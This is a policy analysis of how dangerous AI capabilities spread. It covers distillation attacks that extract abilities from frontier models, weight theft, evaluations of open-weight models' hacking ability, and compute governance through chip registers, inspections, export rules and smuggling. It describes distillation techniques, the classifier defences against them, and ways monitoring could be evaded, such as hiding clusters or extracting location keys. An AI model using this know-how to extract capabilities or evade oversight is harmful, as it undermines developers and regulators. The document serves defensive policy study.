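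Hacking may already be such a field. In October, Anthropic alleged that Z.ai had extracted hacking abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that an American centre had assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, able to build complete exploits. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the allegation is true, abilities that American companies were trying to restrict helped produce a model that anyone can download. Nobody has shown publicly how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from the American models and how much from Z.ai's own work.

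### What it costs to stop distillers

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or caps persistent offenders. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

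The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company can only count the distillation it detects. Even a 99% reduction may leave a useful amount. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, Alibaba's alleged 151 million would drop to about 1.5 million, still ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's researchers probably used only a few thousand samples in their first attempts. But if a distiller needs a hundred times as many accounts to get the same data, some companies may find it cheaper to do more of the work themselves.

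The American agencies recommend stricter identity checks and suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that developers could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. This would make the stolen data less valuable, but honest customers who came under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million, and that it has turned away significant revenue.

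Developers could more easily spot a distillation campaign spread across several services if they compared records. Just Security reports that American developers share little information about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows.

Every answer that helps a customer could also help to train a student model. A developer can reduce this risk by letting fewer people use the model, answering fewer questions or hiding more of the reasoning, but each of these makes the product worth less. Anthropic reduced the risk by giving Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, since a distiller would have needed help from one of them. It lost much of that protection when it sold Fable, which is the same model as Mythos 5, to the public.

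### When a weaker copy is strong enough

Kratsios acknowledged in his memo that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. This is reassuring only while the original is near the rederivation threshold. Suppose that ability could be measured on a single scale, that the threshold is 100, and that a copy reaches 80% of the original's score. If the original's score rises from 110 to 130, the score of a new copy rises from 88 to 104, which is enough to work out the dangerous result, even though the gap between copy and original has grown from 22 points to 26.

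A copy may come close to its teacher in programming but stay far behind in biology, so a single percentage can't describe how close it is in every field. A student can also learn from several teachers. The agencies allege that Chinese companies try to distil the best abilities of each leading American model, and a student that combined those abilities could be better rounded than any one of its teachers.

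A developer that relies on copies being weaker would therefore need to know how far its own model is above the threshold and how much capability a copy loses. It would also have to check again with every new model, because a more capable teacher can produce a more capable copy.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the original model with all its abilities, without having to train anything. As with a downloaded open-weight model, the developer's controls no longer apply. Running a leading model still takes expensive hardware, but far less of it than training one.

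*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), written for the American research institute RAND, sets out the standard framework for protecting against such theft. The framework defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attack that each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
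| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought protection against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years. They recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. This is harder for a developer with many customers, because it needs to run copies of the model in many data centres. Wide customer access therefore increases the risk of theft as well as distillation.

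Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It is roughly RAND's third security level without full protection against insiders.

Insiders are a real danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Mahmood, Ding had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology, intending to benefit China's national AI programme. The pages included details of how Google runs its AI data centres, which could help someone build models, but they didn't contain a model that a thief could run. Mahmood also repeats a claim from a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of leading models, though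 this second-hand account of a belief doesn't confirm any theft.

The costs in RAND's table date from before AI models were good at hacking. OpenAI's researchers recently spent less than $1,300 per flaw to develop exploits for the Linux kernel, so an attacker with a similar model could develop seven with a level 2 budget. A break-in takes more than a kernel exploit, and developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first. But a defence that was adequate against a given budget in 2024 may no longer be enough.

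A stolen model is likely to be shared less widely than a distilled one. A state that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them secret because they give it an advantage over its rivals, so only the people it trusts can use the model. Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, publish their weights. A distilled model may be weaker than a stolen one, but if it is above the threshold and its weights are published, far more people can use it to work out the dangerous result.

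## How fast a fixed capability becomes cheap and widely available

Even if a developer protects its weights and prevents anyone from distilling its model, others can still train an equally capable one. Few can afford to at first, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year, so more developers can afford it over time.

### Why leaders stay ahead while their old abilities spread

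Researchers have long tested image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that identified 93% of the pictures correctly. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain falls like this one with a model in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on chips and gets b operations of computing work, and a training algorithm then turns those operations into a model with performance p:

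b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Combining the two functions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Cheaper chips improve f_h, and f_a improves when researchers find algorithms that need less computation. Both improve over time, so the same spending produces a better model each year.

Better chips and algorithms have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so developers with less money can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, for the richest developer as well as the poorest. If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, the biggest spender therefore stays ahead and reaches each new ability first, while the abilities it reached earlier spread to others.

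The leader's advantage shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves their accuracy. More often, leaders have pulled further ahead, because they raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret. Secret methods also slow the access effect, since smaller developers have to rediscover them.

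Pilz and colleagues point out that performance, such as accuracy in predicting text, can rise smoothly while a capability, such as solving programming problems, appears abruptly. A developer could therefore, without much warning, train a model that can work out the dangerous knowledge again. They also acknowledge that training a large model takes talented engineers as well as chips, so even as costs fall, some developers who can afford to build a model may not be able to.

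### A dangerous result is a fixed target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target moves with the best models. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can concentrate on the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. More and more developers pass that level over time, however expensive it was to reach at first.

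The rederivation threshold is a fixed-capability target, because a dangerous result doesn't become harder to work out when better models appear. Even if the leading developer increases its lead, that lead doesn't keep the result secret once rivals' models also cross the threshold. The threshold may even fall as scientists publish more, because each new paper can leave less for a model to work out.

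Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. As an analogy, she imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium to build. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspectors tracking AI chips would face the same difficulty as the number of chips needed fell. Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread for good.

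### How long a head start lasts

Researchers usually count computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips carry out. Suppose that the first model above the threshold took C FLOP to train, and that the compute needed to match it falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer needs C/gᵗ. Someone with only 1/K as much compute as the first developer can therefore match it when gᵗ = K, which takes

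t = ln K / ln g

years. If the first developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a small company can afford 10²⁴, K is 500. The table gives the company's wait at four different rates. The last column is for a company with 1/500 of the money, which benefits from cheaper chips as well. It assumes that the computing work a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly as it did between 2006 and 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues.

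| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 1/500 of the compute is enough | Years until 1/500 of the money is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 |

An ability that took far more compute to reach would not stay exclusive for much longer, because the wait grows with the logarithm of K, the ratio of the first model's compute to the follower's. If the first model had taken ten times as much compute, the small company would wait another 2.1 years with the compute requirement falling 3-fold a year, or another seven months with it falling 60-fold a year. A large rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would catch up much sooner, in about 18 months at the 3-fold rate and five months at the 60-fold rate.

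The formula applies only to people who train a model themselves. If one of them publishes the weights, anyone else can immediately get the capability for the cost of running the model.

### Why estimates of the rate differ

The 3-fold and 6-fold rates come from work by Ho and colleagues and by the research organisation Epoch AI on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a language model needs for a given result. Figures for image recognition are similar. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Including cheaper chips, the cost would fall about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold implied by the drop from $1,000 to $5 in four years.

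The 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match what someone else has already done. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress in algorithms alone because later developers know that the goal is reachable, as the Nth Country physicists did, and can choose methods that have already worked. They can also train on better data, including the first model's answers.

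Data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, show that catching up can be much faster than the slower rates imply. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. An elevenfold reduction would take more than two years at the rate of 3-fold a year and seven months at 60-fold a year.

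But comparing single models can be misleading. xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released 16 days apart in July 2025, scored 147.4 and 145.8. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much compute to train. Algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in 16 days, so some developers must use far more compute than others for a similar result. A study that compares a first model trained with unusually high compute to a later one trained with little will find that the compute needed fell very fast, even if algorithms hardly changed. Epoch also labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

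The higher rates are more plausible for a dangerous capability if later developers can read about the first developer's methods and train on its model's answers. If the first developer keeps both private, others depend more on general progress, and the lower rates are a better guide.

### Measured lags

Researchers can also directly measure the capability lag, which is the time between the first restricted model with an ability and the first unrestricted one. They usually take an open-weight model and find when a closed model first did equally well on the same tests.

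In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index. In May 2026, it reported that the gap had averaged four months since January. That equals 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model's score is uncertain by several points, so the change from three months to four may mean little.

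The lag also depends heavily on the test. The table gives five estimates for one open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The shortest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page that uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
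| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Hacking tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | General tests combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

AISI's short tasks cover skills such as attacking websites and breaking encryption. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to reveal small differences at that level.

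The simulated attack takes 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

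In July 2026, AISI published an overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

A lag measured on public tests can be too short, because a model may have been trained on their questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

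### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

These lags only cover abilities that an open-weight model has already matched. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Even if open-weight models needed a year to match Mythos Preview, a July test in which they matched closed models from February would give a lag of only five months.

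Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17, and the strongest American models 28.5. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports earlier averages of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. By this measure, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, a closed model five months older, and behind Mythos Preview.

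The difference was greater when the institutes asked models to develop exploits for 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. The assessment was preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the tests the institutes could run. Small differences in score also mean little, since CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark.

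Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, made the same distinction in July. Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Code at detecting one common kind of flaw. But in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, he said that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

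According to the American assessment reported by The Tribune, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, so the gap in this skill may be smaller than Kimi K3's results suggest. But this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in all of the tests above.

OpenAI, another closed developer, caught up sooner. SC Media reports that its GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on the exploit benchmark in July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic expects many other companies to build models of the same class within six to 12 months. An ability can therefore spread among several companies before anyone publishes a model that has it, and a restriction can fail at any of them.

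### Making up for a weaker model with more attempts

Models often do better if the user pays for more reasoning before each answer. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated attack, and The Decoder reports that the model's results were still improving at that limit. A model that falls slightly below the rederivation threshold in a standard test may therefore exceed it when it reasons for longer, without further training.

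Users can also try again, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. At those rates, and if attempts are independent, a user would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 to have a 90% chance of success, and three with Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model are too few to give precise rates, but Kimi K3 plainly needs several times as many attempts as Mythos Preview.

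Low prices can make extra attempts affordable. AISI compared costs on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, solved every time. At advertised prices, these tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so a user could make 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

More attempts help less when a model keeps failing at the same point, as GLM-5.2 did on the network attack. They also help only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can see whether he has broken into a network, but someone with 22 pathogen designs, one of which works, would have to test them in a laboratory or guess. Extra reasoning at run time is therefore likely to close the gap soonest where answers are easy to check.

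### How much a hint can help

Knowing where to look can also make up for a weaker model. After Anthropic described some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the security company AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could find them too. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested identified one of the most prominent flaws. One used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

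The models had a lot of help. Fort, who founded AISLE, gave them the single function that contained the flaw and explained how the surrounding program used it, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of error to look for. On a second, subtler flaw, only one of the eight small models recovered the full published explanation, and another labeled the code sound.

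A critic then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the first flaw when he showed it the repaired code. Fort repeated the test and found that this mistake was common. Of six models that he ran three times on the repaired function, only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in any code it reads will detect every real one, so the earlier score of eight out of eight is much less impressive than it looks.

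Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on how well these models would do searching a whole program unaided. He also didn't let them run code or use tools, which might have improved their results. He argues that a good automated system can supply the context by dividing a program into pieces and showing a model one piece at a time. His *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that works this way, which used cheap models to find real flaws in the core code of two operating systems. AISLE sells security software that doesn't depend on any one model, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

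These tests are good evidence that a hint can greatly reduce the ability a model needs. The rederivation threshold for a dangerous result may therefore fall when somebody announces that a restricted model has found the result and says roughly where to look for it. A developer that announces a discovery to claim credit or warn others could give other models a hint without which they would never have found it.

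### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's estimates for hacking narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's estimates for general ability grew slightly. Reports since then conflict.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap between leading American and Chinese models had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. These gaps don't show how far behind the Chinese models are in time, because two points may represent many months of progress when several models are near the top of what a test can measure.

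The gap was far larger on another general index, from Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's methods contributed to the difference. The article also cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests it could grow to nine months.

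Tom's Hardware gives two reasons for a longer lag. The US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. Better defences should slow later developers down if they catch up quickly by learning from a leader's answers. But both measures are recent, and American companies also released much stronger models in the same months, so it is too early to say how much either measure has lengthened the lag.

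The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and grows until the next one does. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July, but had fallen to ninth by September. If each new open-weight model matches closed models that are four months old, and a new one appears every three months, the lag rises from four months to seven before it drops again, and averages five and a half. Headlines tend to follow releases, so they usually report the lag at its shortest.

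Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, although people keep describing China as catching up. This fits most of the general measurements. But comparisons between countries are only a rough guide to open-weight models, because some Chinese developers keep their best weights private.

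Across the 2026 measurements, open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind on broad sets of tests, with no steady trend. The lag varies more by task than over time. Open-weight models have almost caught up on some tests, but when Kimi K3 came out they were still well short of Mythos Preview on the hardest hacking tasks. The average lag is therefore not a reliable guide to when a particular dangerous ability will become widely available.

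### What hacking tests can indicate about other knowledge

The most careful measurements of the lag are for hacking, and AISI says they don't support inferences about other abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in several fields, with Mythos Preview's outer safeguards switched off so it wouldn't refuse. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
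|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Science problems at olympiad level | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME style) | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Both models answered nearly all the graduate-level science questions correctly, so their similar scores can't show how much better one of them might be at something harder. That gap matters because an open-weight model that was almost level in science would raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons. The questions also have short answers that experts already know. A model that does well on them has the background knowledge needed to work out a dangerous result, but its score doesn't show that it can reach an answer nobody has given it.

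Open-weight models might catch up more slowly in biology than in hacking. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer with enough compute can let a model practise on millions of tasks and reward it when it succeeds. That is harder in biology, where checking an answer often takes an experiment. Restricted models also refuse many questions about biology, which leaves fewer answers for developers to copy through distillation. Refusals may already have had a similar effect in hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed by such a wide margin on exploits. If Moonshot trained it on an American model's answers, filters could have blocked many of the most useful ones. This is only a hypothesis, and the results could be explained equally well by Moonshot having spent less effort on hacking.

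There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Much of biology is in published papers that every developer can use, and a dangerous result might need only a modest step beyond them. A several-month lag in carrying out a 32-step attack doesn't imply any lag in taking one such step.

The virus-shell test that Anthropic described when it launched Fable 5 would be a better way to measure the lag for working out biological facts, because its answers were unpublished. Researchers could give it to each leading open-weight model as it appeared, instead of inferring the lag from performance on hacking or on questions whose answers are already in textbooks.

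## Limiting computing power to enforce a restriction

Developers need a large number of chips to train a model as capable as a restricted one, even if they reject safeguards. If governments can't persuade every developer to restrict its models, they could try to control who gets the chips, which researchers call compute governance. This could lengthen the capability lag or, in principle, stop some developers from ever catching up.

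### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects, and two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time.

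Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI computing power, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Its building needs permits and a large power connection, although an owner could hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Whoever holds the chips can shut a user out by disconnecting the chips, and officials can count chips and look up their speeds.

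Very few companies make the best chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing these data-centre chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced ones. TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A government with authority over one of these companies can therefore affect what developers can buy almost anywhere.

Limiting compute works better during training than afterwards. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, which officials would have little chance of finding. Training the same model may take tens of thousands.

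### Following a chip from the factory to the training run

Enforcement would begin with a register of who owns each chip and a licence for each sale abroad. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register, but none exists. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US government extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026 because it thought chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt.

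A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them, so cloud providers would have to check who their customers are. American rules were long unclear about such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries, and how data centres opened in Southeast Asia to serve them. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s.

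Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the exporter must resolve the doubt before selling. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a covered company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

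Under a limit on computing power, developers would report any training run above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold for most models but only 10²³ FLOP for those trained on biological sequences. Developers may still train models above these thresholds, but they take on duties such as reporting.

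Someone also has to check that the reports are true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed scheme for this. Each chip would occasionally record, at a random moment, a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering, and ask for the transcript behind each fingerprint. They would then test whether the training described in the transcript produces that fingerprint, using methods meant to keep the developer's data and weights secret.

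Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by finding just one chip that took part in it. If a fraction q of all chips took part, and inspectors could tell from each one's log, the chance that a random sample of s chips includes at least one of them is 1−(1−q)ˢ. The same formula made containment by many developers look fragile, but here it helps the enforcer because a violator has to hide every chip used. Assuming a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

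Shavit's scheme still has a large gap because the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and he knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI training on the chip. Until someone finds one, he wrote, some chips must be exempt, and inspectors can confirm compliance only for the chips the owner lets them monitor.

Later proposals add checks that don't depend on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests installing cameras in data centres, and comparing buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not be sure how they were being used.

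Finally, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that use a secret key to prove their location remotely, and warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Sastry and colleagues also consider chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator renews their licence. They would reserve this for extreme risks, because a hacker who took control of the mechanism could shut down computers that people depend on.

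Tracking chips is closer to practical use than shutting them down remotely. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. This should help honest companies notice missing chips. It is less useful against a government with unlimited physical access to the hardware. Shavit thought such a government could defeat a chip's own security, so his scheme also relies on inspectors examining chips for damage.

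### How many places inspectors would have to watch

How hard a restriction is to enforce depends on how many chips a forbidden training run needs. Suppose a model able to work out a dangerous result takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. One chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 160,000 chips. That number falls quickly at the threefold and sixfold yearly rates discussed in the previous section.

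The table also shows how this affects inspectors. It is based on an assumed world stock equivalent to 20 million H100s, a round figure derived from Epoch AI's remark that one million was about 5% of the cumulative total. The third column gives the chips' power use, based on figures in Sastry and colleagues. The fourth gives the largest number of separate clusters of the necessary size that the world's chips could form. The last gives the number of chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90% chance of finding one that took part, if every chip kept an accurate log. The figures are rounded.

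| When the run takes place | H100s needed for 90 days | Power (megawatts) | Possible clusters | Chips to sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 160,000 | 200 | 125 | 290 |
| After 2 years, threefold fall | 18,000 | 23 | 1,100 | 2,600 |
| After 4 years, threefold fall | 2,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| After 2 years, sixfold fall | 4,500 | 6 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| After 4 years, sixfold fall | 120 | 0.16 | 160,000 | 370,000 |

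Today, inspectors would look for a site that uses as much power as a large industrial plant, and at most about 125 such sites could exist. In four years, they would have to consider up to 10,000 possible clusters at the slower rate and 160,000 at the faster one, and the smallest cluster would fit in an ordinary server room. The number of chips they need to sample would grow just as fast, because the participating chips would make up a smaller share of the total.

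If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, and the sample is repeated every 90 days, one or two inspectors would be enough today. Four years later, the same assurance would take about 90 inspectors at the threefold rate and 1,500 at the sixfold rate. That would be affordable on a military budget, but the inspectors would also need permission to enter thousands of businesses, universities and government buildings.

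These figures are based on a constant stock of chips, but the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate for four years, it would be 39 times as large, and so would the figures in the last two columns of the table's four-year rows. Each newer chip has the computing power of several H100s, so inspectors would have fewer chips to count, but a forbidden run would also need fewer chips.

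Legal thresholds have the same weakness. At the threefold rate, the example run would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within about 18 months and below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in under four years. The American limit on rented computing power, about 750 H100s, would be enough for a 90-day run after five years at the threefold rate or three years at the sixfold rate.

Governments could keep lowering their thresholds, but they would then have to monitor more and more people whose work is harmless. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy. If regulators follow that advice, a run that once needed a large data centre will eventually become too small for them to monitor.

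Some dangerous models may be that small from the start. AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the figure Sastry and colleagues give for models like GPT-4. Under the assumptions above, 32 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days. AlphaFold 2 was not a general reasoner and could not have worked out a weapon design by itself, but it shows why the executive order set a much lower threshold for biological models. A limit strict enough to cover such models would affect many laboratories.

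### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Export licences work only if chips stay where their buyers say they will. Epoch AI's middle estimate was that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports alone accounted for nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

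The middle estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock was smuggled to China, so the controls kept nearly all chips from being smuggled there. But 660,000 H100s would be enough for four runs like the one in the example at once, if one developer could gather and connect them. Smuggling that barely changes the balance of computing power between two countries may therefore be more than enough to end containment.

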